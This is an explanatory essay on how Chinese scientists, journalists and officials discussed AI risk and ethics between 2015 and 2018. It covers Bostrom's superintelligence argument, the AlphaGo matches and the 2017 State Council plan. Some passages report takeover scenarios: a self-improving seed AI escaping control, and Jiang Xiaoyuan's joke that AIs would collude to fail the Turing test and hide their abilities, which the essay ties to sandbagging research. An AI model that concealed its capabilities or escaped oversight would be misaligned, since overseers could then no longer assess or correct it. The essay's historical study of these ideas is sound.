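# Early Chinese reception of AI risk and ethics, 2015 to 2018

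## How did the idea of dangerous superintelligent AI reach Chinese readers in 2015?

Between 2015 and 2018, Chinese scientists, philosophers, journalists and officials argued about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become dangerous and what ethical rules it needed. The government did not issue national principles for governing AI until June 2019. Much of the argument began with ideas from abroad. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting since 2005 that computers would overtake humans by 2045, and in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book warning about machines far cleverer than people. In 2015 both men's ideas reached general Chinese readers, often at second hand.

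Chinese writers of the period distinguished weak AI, which handles particular tasks such as filtering spam, from strong AI (强人工智能), a machine with general intelligence at the human level. Many also assumed that strong AI would have consciousness or a will of its own, so a sceptic could dismiss the danger by denying that machines would be conscious. Superintelligence (超级智能) means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The singularity (奇点) is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is not part of the definition. Yang (2016) interviewed the British roboticist Murray Shanahan in Beijing for *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*. Shanahan expected a singularity eventually but declined to say when.

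In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a machine with greater general intelligence. His argument does not depend on when such a machine arrives or whether it is conscious. The danger begins with a "seed AI", which can improve its own design. Each improvement makes it better at producing the next, and according to *Machine Smart*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Bostrom has in mind a rise in intelligence that takes seconds, hours or days. A system that far ahead could neutralise its rivals and take control of the future, and nothing guarantees that it would be kind. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal outline of the argument, lists two claims that support this last point. Under the orthogonality thesis,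 a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. A machine could therefore destroy people without any hostility towards them. Humans would design the seed AI, but they would have to get its goals right before it outgrew their control.

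### The routes into Chinese

Chinese newspapers carried warnings about AI before 2015. Science and Technology Daily's *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (2014) ("Where Is Robot 'Evolution' Stuck?") reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking had said on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. The newspaper mentioned his remark alongside films in which robots rule the world.

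Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was also available in Chinese, with a cover line giving 2045 as the year computer intelligence surpasses humans. Liu Liyuan (2015) opens *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?") with that cover and explains the reasoning behind the date. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that more advanced societies can advance faster, so progress keeps speeding up. He estimated that the pace of development in 2000 was five times the 20th-century average, and that the 21st century would bring a thousand times the progress of the 20th.

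A blog post probably reached more people than either book. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence". A Chinese translation followed in February and spread on the messaging app WeChat, under a title describing it as the strongest argument yet, in three parts, that AI would reach the singularity. The evidence that it spread comes from a critic, Wang (2015), who complained in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") that the essay had circulated widely and left many readers asking whether humanity could do anything but wait for death, though he gave no figures. Wang quoted Urban's conclusion, which compares a newborn superintelligence to an all-powerful god and says people can only wonder whether it will be kind. Urban had drawn on Bostrom as well as Kurzweil, so some Chinese readers probably learned of Bostrom's argument from the post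 without reading his book.

The idea got a more prominent introduction on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on Hainan island, where Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, interviewed Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Earlier that month, Li had proposed a "China Brain" project and, according to the South China Morning Post, suggested that the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, should help make China a world leader in AI.

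Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a note from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes him as wanting "vastly more effort" on AI safety than on advancing AI. Gates agreed, and said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes Gates most fully. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it runs on a very slow computer with little memory, and each new brain has to start over. Once engineers put such an algorithm into silicon, he said, the machine would pass the human level almost at once and could then read everything on the internet, which people had in effect been building as its library. Gates could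 not understand how others failed to see "what a huge challenge this is". Tegmark (2015) repeated that remark with approval in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*. Gates's recorded remarks cover the part of Bostrom's case that concerns speed, but contain little about why the machine's goals might be bad.

It is hard to tell how much of the conversation reached a Chinese audience. Liu Zheng's *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015), published the same day in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, reported that Gates had mentioned the book. But it garbled the passage about the learning algorithm into an earlier remark by Musk about "mathematical models of the evolution of man". It also has Musk asking for the "safety" of AI and then, in the same sentence, for "security". Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, and Musk's words had probably been translated into Chinese and back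 into English. Translators of Chinese writing on AI have to choose between the two whenever the word appears. The references to Boao that are easiest to trace are Western. They include the notes from Cambridge and from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, which quotes what Gates said "during a talk in China". Baidu did not adopt the alarm as a company view either. *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), published that September, is about its chief scientist, Andrew Ng.

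Bostrom's book, which Gates recommended, also came out in Chinese in 2015, but there is little evidence that people read it. Neither Liu Liyuan, who names Kurzweil, Hawking and the American writer James Barrat, nor Wang mentions Bostrom. An older essay with a related argument, Yudkowsky (2006), was translated as *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk"), but the translation is undated and nothing shows who read it. Firmer evidence of interest comes from May 2016, after the program AlphaGo had beaten human champions at the board game Go, when Yang described such concepts as "hotly discussed" in China's technology industry. For a much more recent study, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a researcher collected more than 60 mainland media items about just four Western essays. No comparable coverage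 of Bostrom's book from 2015 has been found.

### Wenhui Bao asks about the Terminator

Liu Liyuan's article first appeared in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao on 17 April 2015, less than three weeks after Boao. Its original headline was "Is AI Humanity's 'Terminator'?" Later that year, the scientific journal *Science & Technology Review* reprinted it in a special issue for the World Robot Conference, so it reached scientists as well as newspaper readers.

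Liu sorts the worries about AI into three layers. In the first, people misuse the technology or its defects injure them. In the second, which is philosophical, people leave every decision to computers and lose both their role as decision-makers and the meaning of their lives. In the third, which Liu calls the most frightening, an AI turns bad and, driven by consciousness, attacks humans. Liu therefore spends much of the article on whether a machine could ever be conscious. Bostrom's scenario doesn't fit easily into these layers, because his machine causes harm by competently pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly, and it may not be conscious at all.

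Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that people should worry about AI. He rejected the common sceptical argument that AI cannot surpass human beings because it is an imitation of them. No theorem forbids a creation from surpassing its maker, he said, and children are often cleverer than their parents. He granted that the machines of 2015 were very far from human level, but said that breakthroughs are unpredictable and one might come soon. Strong AI could take decades, he said, and estimates for the further step to superintelligence ran from two years to thirty. He said humans would begin to lose control when strong AI arrived and would lose it completely with superintelligence. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humanity was doing.

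Jiang's best evidence was a board-game program on his own computer, which improved by studying strong players' games online until he could seldom beat it. Then he found an old gambit from the Ming dynasty that no online database recorded, and his winning rate rose from under 20 per cent to 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this weakness with a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. A program that came up with such a rule by itself would frighten Jiang, though he admitted there was no proof that this had ever happened. He also doubted that people would notice in time. He joked that if AIs ever did rebel, they would first agree never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, so that nobody would be on guard. The problem is real, because a test of ability fails if the machine can hide the ability.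 AI researchers now study this deliberate underperformance, which they call "sandbagging". It also makes Jiang's position hard to refute, since on his account a machine that fails the test might either lack the ability or be hiding it.

Much of this came from fiction. Jiang illustrated the leap to superintelligence with the film *Lucy* and the danger of networked machines with *Eagle Eye* and the series *Person of Interest*. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained about people who bring up science fiction whenever machine intelligence is discussed. Jiang's defence was that Western science fiction had become a place to question research and imagine where it could go wrong. He and Mu Yunqiu had just translated a selection of stories from the journal *Nature*, about ten of them on AI. Jiang also built an argument on an idea from Isaac Asimov, who had supposed that a robot's body limits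 its intelligence because computers can shrink only so far. Jiang pointed out that a robot on the internet escapes that limit, and that a networked intelligence would not need a body at all.

Jay Lee (李杰), who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance systems at the University of Cincinnati, took the other side. He said that machines learn only within their programs and in the fields people assign to them. "Software does not think for itself," he said, and a human must write it. He also argued that nobody could program inspiration, the sudden insight that a single piece of information can set off in a person. In his view, computers beat people at tasks with a definite target, such as typing speed or calculation, but cannot compete where people act on moral values. Lee thought an AI might defeat one person but was unlikely to exceed the combined wisdom of a society.

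Liu also argued that people learn by having bodies that touch and move through their surroundings, and that much of what they learn this way is hard to write down as rules. Walking on two legs comes naturally to people after millions of years of evolution, but a robot needs enormous computation to do it. Chen Zifu (陈自富), a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university with a background in computing, added that human intelligence combines knowledge (知), emotion (情) and will (意). IBM's Watson had beaten the best American quiz players, but nobody considered it a complete person. Chen expected that in thirty-odd years computers would help ordinary people make tolerable decisions about savings accounts and shares. He thought copying the brain would be much harder, because scientists could not yet explain the nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons, while a human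 has about 100 billion. He expected it to take decades, perhaps more than a century, to work out most of the brain's principles.

These replies are better evidence that machines differ from people than that machines are safe. A system could skilfully pursue a badly chosen goal without inspiration, legs or religious feeling, and Chen's estimate applies only to advanced AI built by imitating the brain. Chen, one of the article's sceptics, seems to have recognised this gap, and his remarks come closer than anything else in the article to Bostrom's problem of control. He told Liu it was frightening that nobody knows what machines will learn from human knowledge or how they will use it. He also said that human values conflict and that people could not control which ones a machine formed.

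### Huang Tiejun's superbrain

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a computer scientist at Peking University, was far more confident about copying the brain. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises a 2015 article in which he discussed a "superbrain", a machine intelligence that could match or surpass the human one. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain in physical devices or in simulation. Given the exponential pace of technology, he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Besides imitating the brain, he argued, machines would have growing stores of data to learn from and better hardware than nerve tissue, and they could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly.

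Huang looked forward to the AI self-improvement that drives the catastrophe in Bostrom's account. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people might transcend their physical limits and merge into its evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". His hope depends on greater intelligence bringing a broader mind, contrary to the orthogonality thesis.

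His deadline has passed, and it is still unclear whether he was right. By 2025 machines outperformed people at many intellectual tasks, but they did so using language models trained on text, not copies of the brain, and researchers still disagreed about whether they surpassed human intelligence as a whole.

Huang went on to lead the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute founded in 2018, and he grew more worried. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, now the more common name for human-level AI. They attributed the risks to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram ranks the paper among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the subject but finds it muddled, partly because it treats consciousness as a danger in one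 place and as something to develop in another. In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in building models beyond GPT-4. He has since said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, meaning that he prefers faster work on defences, which is in some tension with a pause.

### William Wang's charge of junk science

William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student in machine learning and language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote his June 2015 column to calm readers alarmed by Urban's essay. He asked whether "singularity theory" counted as science by the standard of the US National Academy of Sciences, which defines a scientific theory as a well-supported explanation of some aspect of the natural world that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang found that singularity theory had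 no rigorous mathematical statement or proof, no practical technique, no measure that anyone could check and no repeatable experiment. He added that it had yielded no useful technology in the ten years since Kurzweil's book and that mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it. He searched the paper archive of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and found nothing by Kurzweil or about his theory.

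Wang's criticism of Kurzweil's "law" is fair, but his tests are a poor way to decide whether anyone should worry. A warning about a technology that nobody has built cannot rest on repeatable experiments, and the same tests would have ruled out a warning about atomic bombs in 1935.

The rest of his attack is personal. Wang reproduces eight marks of junk science from a 2010 article by the American broadcaster CBS. According to this list, Kurzweil plays on fear, exploits popular culture, relies on celebrities instead of scientific argument, appeals to authority, invents evidence, dismisses real science such as climate research, calls on his family to vouch for him and uses gullible reporters. Wang also attributes a commercial motive to Kurzweil, who sold longevity supplements and wrote of taking 250 pills a day to live until the singularity. Wang overstates his case when he denies Kurzweil any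 research background, since Kurzweil's company had built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s. He also never addresses Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on Kurzweil's character.

Wang also argued that the state of the technology made it "completely unnecessary" for people to fear for their safety. Speech recognisers made very high rates of errors with children, old people and strong regional accents. Machine translation from Chinese and Arabic into English was poor, and he included a photograph of a sign whose English text read "Translate server error". Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had improved the classification of images and text but had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. Many researchers, including Eduard Hovy, doubted that computers understood meaning at all. Hovy liked to ask what the word "buy" meant to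 a program in a simple sentence about buying a car. As for robots that might exterminate humanity, Wang repeated his colleague Justine Cassell's remark that their batteries would be flat in twenty minutes.

Brundage (2015) had an answer to critics of this kind in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, his review of Bostrom's book that same summer. He argued that they point to the limits of present AI, while Bostrom was writing about what might follow once those limits were gone. Many of the limits Wang listed have since gone. As of late 2026, general-purpose models translate Chinese fluently, and reason, plan and write software at a level that his column gave readers no reason to expect.

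## How did China react when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie?

The warnings of 2015 were about machines that nobody had built, but in March 2016 Chinese audiences watched an existing program win at the board game Go. The program, AlphaGo, was made by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. It beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean player with 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player ranked first in the world, by three games to nil in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai.

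Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. There are about 10 to the power of 170 possible positions, far too many for a computer to check. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the program chose moves without checking them all. One neural network picked out promising moves, a second estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The program first studied games between human experts, then played thousands of games against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. In the second game in Seoul, it made a move that DeepMind thought a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Lee Sedol said the move changed his mind about whether a machine could be creative.

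People have played Go in China since at least the sixth century BCE, and under the Tang dynasty it was one of the four accomplishments of a Confucian scholar. According to The World of Chinese, a magazine that covered the Wuzhen match, Japanese players dominated the game for much of the 20th century, and Go became a matter of patriotism in China after a run of humiliating defeats. In 1959, Foreign Minister Chen Yi declared, "When the country rises, Go develops." The "Go fever" of the 1980s began when Nie Weiping beat one leading Japanese player after another.

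### The 280 million viewers

Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing, wrote in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that the games in Seoul "drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers". The same number appears earlier in Google DeepMind's entry for the 2016 Cannes Lions, an advertising award, but as the audience "on YouTube and on TV around the world" (Love the Work, 2016). The World of Chinese also mentions 280 million live viewers, without saying where they were. Most likely the figure began as a worldwide total and was later repeated as a Chinese one, although Kai-Fu Lee may have had another source. Google DeepMind now gives a lower worldwide figure, "over 200 million".

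Google's figures for China alone are smaller. Just after the match, Google reported that tens of millions of people there had watched live streams and that a hashtag about the match had drawn 200 million page views, which can include repeat visits, on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A year later Google put the online audience in China at 60 million, according to the Associated Press report by McDonald (2017), *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*. That figure leaves out anyone who followed the games only on Chinese television, and Google had a reason to prefer large numbers. Even so, tens of millions is a very large audience for a board game. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) describes the match as "daily fodder in both traditional and new media".

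### Reassurance in the press

Three researchers later compared Chinese and American news coverage of AlphaGo and the Seoul match. They found that the Chinese press was more likely to frame the program as non-threatening, and attributed this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go.

Jiang Peng's (2016) report in Wenhui Bao, which had asked a year earlier whether AI was humanity's Terminator, fits the finding. After AlphaGo's third win, Jiang wrote that there was no point yet in discussing whether AI would defeat or destroy humanity, and that the program's ability to learn and China's own position in AI deserved more attention. Chinese scholars told the paper that the country's AI research and applications were both just starting and urgently needed to catch up.

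Other Chinese writers were less calm. *Science & Technology Review*, in a round-up of reactions, described Go as the last fortress of human intelligence and reported worries that AI might defeat human wisdom completely. The day after the final game, a commentator in *Science and Technology Daily* argued that consciousness has a material basis in neurons and chemicals, so deciphering it was only a matter of time. He thought AlphaGo was weak in open, complicated positions, and that human society was the most open and complicated of all. He wanted to believe that machines would never understand how to manage it. If one ever tried, he wrote, human civilisation would have reached its end. He argued that his generation had set machines on the road, so it had a duty to start drawing the map and writing the traffic rules at once.

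One weakness of the cultural explanation is that a game so bound up with national pride could just as easily have made the machine look more threatening to Chinese readers. Coverage of AI was also positive when it had nothing to do with Go. Researchers in Zurich and Mannheim studied 140,000 articles about AI that appeared between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. They used software to group the articles by topic and compared the number of positive and negative words. Articles from both sources were strongly positive, mostly about the economic promise of AI, and dominated by companies and government bodies. This similarity surprised the researchers, who had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. They found no prevalent topic on People's Daily Online concerned with society or ethics. Counting words is a crude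 measure of attitudes, since an enthusiastic article can contain a serious warning, but it is unlikely to miss a large critical debate.

State influence would explain this similarity better than the culture of Go. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) points out that the authorities censor social media and guide opinion there, sometimes through paid commentators. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a later analysis of state-aligned Chinese media that found plenty of national pride and optimism but almost no discussion of risk. Commercial interest probably mattered too, because technology companies wrote or inspired much of what appeared on WeChat.

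Part of the gap may also come from the American side. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news about AI across regions and finds that North American outlets stress caution unusually strongly, which is closely associated with the general negativity of North American news. If this was already true in 2016, an ordinary Chinese newspaper would have looked reassuring next to an American one even without the influence of censors or Confucian scholars. A comparison with newspapers in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, where many people play Go and the press is free, would help separate these explanations.

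Despite the cheerful tone, some people in China did discuss the ethics of AI. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched WeChat and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, for posts about "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020. They analysed 395 WeChat posts and 372 Zhihu posts, and found a broad range of concerns. Academic researchers wrote almost half of the WeChat posts, while members of the general public wrote most of the Zhihu posts. The foreign rules that WeChat authors cited most often were the Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Because Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched only for posts about ethics, their results show that the debate existed but not that it reached many readers. Some of the posts also date from after 2018.

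### Yang Xiongli's case against panic

Yang Xiongli (杨雄里), a neurobiologist at Fudan University in Shanghai and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the fullest scientific case for the reassuring view in an editorial after the Seoul match. He had written something similar in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

Yang Xiongli was not surprised that Lee Sedol lost. He argued that choosing a move in Go is a kind of reasoning by calculation, and that its result can in principle be worked out, however complicated it gets. Computers calculate faster than people, so he thought their victory was only a matter of time. He also denied that the contest was really between a human and a machine. In his view, AlphaGo embodied the collective intelligence of DeepMind's team, so Lee had lost to a group of very clever scientists.

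Yang Xiongli then separated intelligence from calculation. He borrowed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's definition of intelligence as what you use when you don't know what to do, and concluded that its core is creativity. Human creativity depends on a brain of 86 billion neurons, joined by as many as 100 trillion connections that keep changing as a person learns. Scientists understood only a small part of this, and AlphaGo's designers had used only a little of that knowledge. He therefore argued that machines might approach human intelligence, and even surpass it in some respects, but could never exceed it as a whole. He compared this to the way human knowledge draws closer to absolute truth without ever exhausting it.

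He told his readers not to panic, but he also asked them to prepare for intelligent robots, which he said would inevitably enter society and become, in a sense, members of it. He wrote that people should immediately start considering how such machines would fit into the existing world, how to limit any harmful tendencies in them, and how to calm excessive human reactions.

The argument about the team is weak, because nobody at DeepMind could have beaten Lee Sedol. The designers built something that could do what they could not, which is what worries people about more capable machines. The claim of a permanent limit relies on an analogy and on the assumption that machines must copy the brain to become intelligent. As of late 2026, the limit looks doubtful because AI systems have solved problems that the best human specialists could not, which is creative work by Piaget's definition, even if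 people remain better at some ordinary tasks. But Yang Xiongli's practical advice does not depend on the limit. A machine that surpasses people only "in some respects" could still do great harm if those respects included planning or persuasion.

In May 2016 Citic Press published a Chinese edition of *The Technological Singularity* by the British roboticist Murray Shanahan. A China Daily article about the book described three routes to human-level AI. Engineers could copy a brain in a computer, build an intelligence from scratch, or combine the two methods. The article gave AlphaGo's neural networks as an example of building from scratch, and so presented the program as a step on a possible route to the singularity. Yang Xiongli, by contrast, considered AlphaGo a product of human cleverness.

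### Ke Jie and the broadcast ban

After the match in Seoul, Ke Jie announced on Weibo that AlphaGo could not beat him, and his following there rose from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week. Around the new year of 2017, the program played online under the name "Master" and won 60 games against leading professionals, including Ke Jie. His tone had changed by the time he faced AlphaGo in Wuzhen, where he lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and said afterwards that the program had become "a god of Go". He resigned the other two games. During the last, he left the stage for nearly 20 minutes, and word spread through the hall that he was weeping.

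Some Go teachers had meanwhile become less gloomy. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes Jianlun Qian, who taught about 50 preschool children in Wuzhen. In 2016 he had felt a sense of crisis about the game's future. A year later he was indifferent to the result and was thinking about "how to use AI to help us". Yang Rong, a retired professional who had captained Ke Jie's team, told The World of Chinese that AlphaGo played moves that teachers used to scold children for trying, and he wondered whether strict training had held players back. These two views may not be representative, and Lin Jianchao of the Chinese Weiqi Association was less enthusiastic. He said the game was an experiment for Google but a career and a heritage for Chinese players.

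Most people in China could not watch Ke Jie lose. McDonald reported that censors had blocked Google's online broadcast of the first game, that there was no television coverage, and that Chinese news reports were brief and left out Google's name. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, confirmed that neither the state broadcaster CCTV nor the video platform Youku showed the game. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) quotes a leaked notice that prohibited live coverage "in any form, without exception", even as text. Nobody has identified who issued the notice, but a video editor in Shanghai told Quartz that her company had received a ban on 19 May and called its staff back from Wuzhen. According to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, fans could still follow the moves on sites such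 as Bilibili, which copied them onto their own boards as the players made them.

The government gave no reason for restricting coverage, but the cause was probably Google's involvement. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking, and in 2017 it was trying to return. One journalist told Quartz that his publication could not mention Google, and another that hers could not write about its products. Some observers suspected that officials did not want the country to watch a Chinese champion lose to an American company's machine, but newspapers could still report that Ke Jie had lost. Nothing suggests that the censors were worried about frightening people with AI.

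### The "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans and led their government to create NASA. In his account, the match against Lee Sedol in Seoul set off "an artificial intelligence fever" in China overnight. He noted that the government issued its national AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat. Kai-Fu Lee invested in Chinese technology companies, so he saw the excitement first-hand and stood to gain from it.

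The Chinese government was interested in AI before either match. In March 2015, Robin Li of Baidu asked it to back a national AI project. That July, the State Council issued its "Internet Plus" policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, available in English as DigiChina's *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan* (2015). AI was only the eleventh sub-item in the policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*.

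On 23 May 2016, ten weeks after the Seoul match, the government announced a three-year AI programme. Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016) lists projects including smart cars, home appliances, wearable devices and robots, and says the aim was to bring China level with the rest of the world by 2018. Several ministries issued the programme jointly under the "Internet Plus" name, so they are unlikely to have started it from nothing after the match in March. The match may still have sped up their work or made the programme more ambitious, since AI had moved in ten months from eleventh place on a list to a programme of its own.

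The Wuzhen match is unlikely to have triggered China's AI push. According to MIT Technology Review, the government had already added AI to its innovation strategy for the years to 2030 before Ke Jie played. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the national plan of July 2017 names the three-year programme among its foundations. The match was also less visible to the public than Sputnik, which Americans could see crossing the sky, because Chinese television did not show Ke Jie at all.

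The evidence that AlphaGo raised ambitions is better outside government. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported AlphaGo's 60 online wins for a state newspaper, then immediately asked where China's own AI was heading. Investors told them that every start-up now needed an AI strategy, as it had once needed a mobile one. They also reported an official target of an AI market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018. That was about 15 billion dollars, the same sum that MIT Technology Review said the government had pledged to invest, so the magazine may have mistaken a target for the market's size for public spending. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, as many as 120 students were coming to a machine-learning course with 60 places.

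The effect on concern about risk was smaller and is harder to trace. Science and Technology Daily's commentator and Yang Xiongli both called for preparation because of what they had seen in Seoul, but neither proposed a specific rule or institution. Kai-Fu Lee wrote that as he watched Ke Jie lose, he feared mass unemployment and the social turmoil that would follow it, not the killer robots that "some prominent technologists warn of".

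## What did the 2017 plan and the 2018 white paper say about safety and ethics?

After AlphaGo, scientists and journalists called for preparation but did not draft any rules. Officials began to do so in two documents. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and in January 2018 a government standards institute published a White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization. In both, officials called for AI to be *anquan*, which can mean either "safe" or "secure", so an English reader's impression of the documents depends a good deal on the translator.

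### One word for safety and security

In the 2017 plan, the translators at DigiChina rendered the same four characters, 安全监管, in two ways. They wrote "safety supervision" in a sentence about international research on robots and "security supervision" in the heading of a later passage. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and faults, while security usually means protection from attackers, hostile states or unrest, so the choice affects whether readers picture engineers and inspectors or police and intelligence officers. Both translations are defensible. The later passage begins with the effects of AI on national security and state secrets, but it goes on to jobs, ethics and the testing of products.

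The English translation of the State Council's general aim varies in the same way. AI is to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one place and "secure and controllable" in another, though the Chinese word is *anquan* both times. A Chinese official did not have to choose between the two meanings, and could apply the phrase to a faulty car, a hacked camera or a political threat. When the State Council wanted to be specific, it added a word, as in 国家安全 (national security) or 网络安全 (cybersecurity). Where it did not, an argument that relies only on the English word "safety" or "security" is weak.

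### The 2017 plan

The 2017 plan is mainly about national strength. According to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science and technology, called it a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. The plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI overall by 2030 and become, in DigiChina's translation, "the world's primary AI innovation center". The word for "primary", 主要, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean "a major world centre", but the ambition to lead is clear on either reading.

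In the 2017 plan, the State Council set out the risks in one paragraph of the opening survey. It described AI as a disruptive technology that might change the structure of employment, disturb law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It said these problems could have far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. It therefore told officials to develop AI vigorously while taking the risks very seriously, acting early to prevent them and minimizing them. The English translation gets two references to ethics wrong. It has "legal and social theories" where the Chinese text refers to law and social ethics (社会伦理), and near the end it calls ethical challenges "theoretical".

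Ethics shared its deadlines with industry:

| Deadline | Technology and core AI industry | Ethics, law and *anquan* |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced; over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies; over 400 billion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI *anquan* |
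| 2030 | World-leading overall; over 1 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

The 2017 plan's ethical targets are much harder to check than its target of an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan, because the State Council never defined what a "more complete" system would be.

The plan is more specific in its chapter on supporting measures. Officials were to study civil and criminal liability for AI, set up a system for tracing problems and holding people to account, and clarify the legal subjects involved and their rights and duties. DigiChina translates "legal subject" as "the main body of AI", which obscures a question Chinese lawyers would recognise, whether a machine could ever be a legal subject. Officials were to write safety rules for self-driving cars and service robots early, since these products were comparatively close to use. They were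 also to write a code of ethics and conduct for people who research, develop and design AI products, assess the potential harms and benefits of AI more thoroughly, and work out responses to emergencies.

In the same passage the State Council proposed international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) without explaining what it meant. *Yihua* (异化) is the usual Chinese word for Karl Marx's concept of alienation, in which something that people have made becomes a power over them. The phrase may therefore refer to robots escaping human control. If so, it is the closest the plan comes to Bostrom's argument, but one undefined term is weak evidence that the State Council had that scenario in mind.

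The State Council's 2017 plan called on scientists to create hybrid systems, combining people and machines, whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. It also listed work on mathematical models of general AI. The plan called for AI that people could interpret and for tools to test the *anquan* (safety or security) of algorithms, but it never discussed what might happen if the more ambitious research succeeded.

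The 2017 plan called for two tiers of supervision, covering everything from the algorithm to the finished application. Developers would answer for a system's design, and officials would oversee its use. The State Council also wanted heavier penalties for misusing data, invading privacy and violating ethics. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Retraining workers was an obvious early task, and the plan has a separate passage on it. But putting ethics off makes less sense, since companies and police forces were already using facial recognition in 2017.

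The State Council wanted much more surveillance. Its 2017 plan called for police equipment that would combine video analysis with biometric identification. It also described AI's ability to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time for the authorities to respond as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The plan thus treated AI as both a threat to *anquan* (safety or security) and a means of providing it. It listed invasion of privacy among the dangers of AI but did not explain who would protect people's privacy from the state.

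Little in the plan bound anyone outside the government. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments, ministries and its own agencies, and told them to implement it conscientiously. Within the Chinese state this was a real order, backed by an implementation office at the Ministry of Science and Technology and annual reviews. But the plan created no offences or licences and gave companies no new legal duties. Most of its ethical measures were instructions to officials to study a question or start building a system, so any rules for companies still had to be written.

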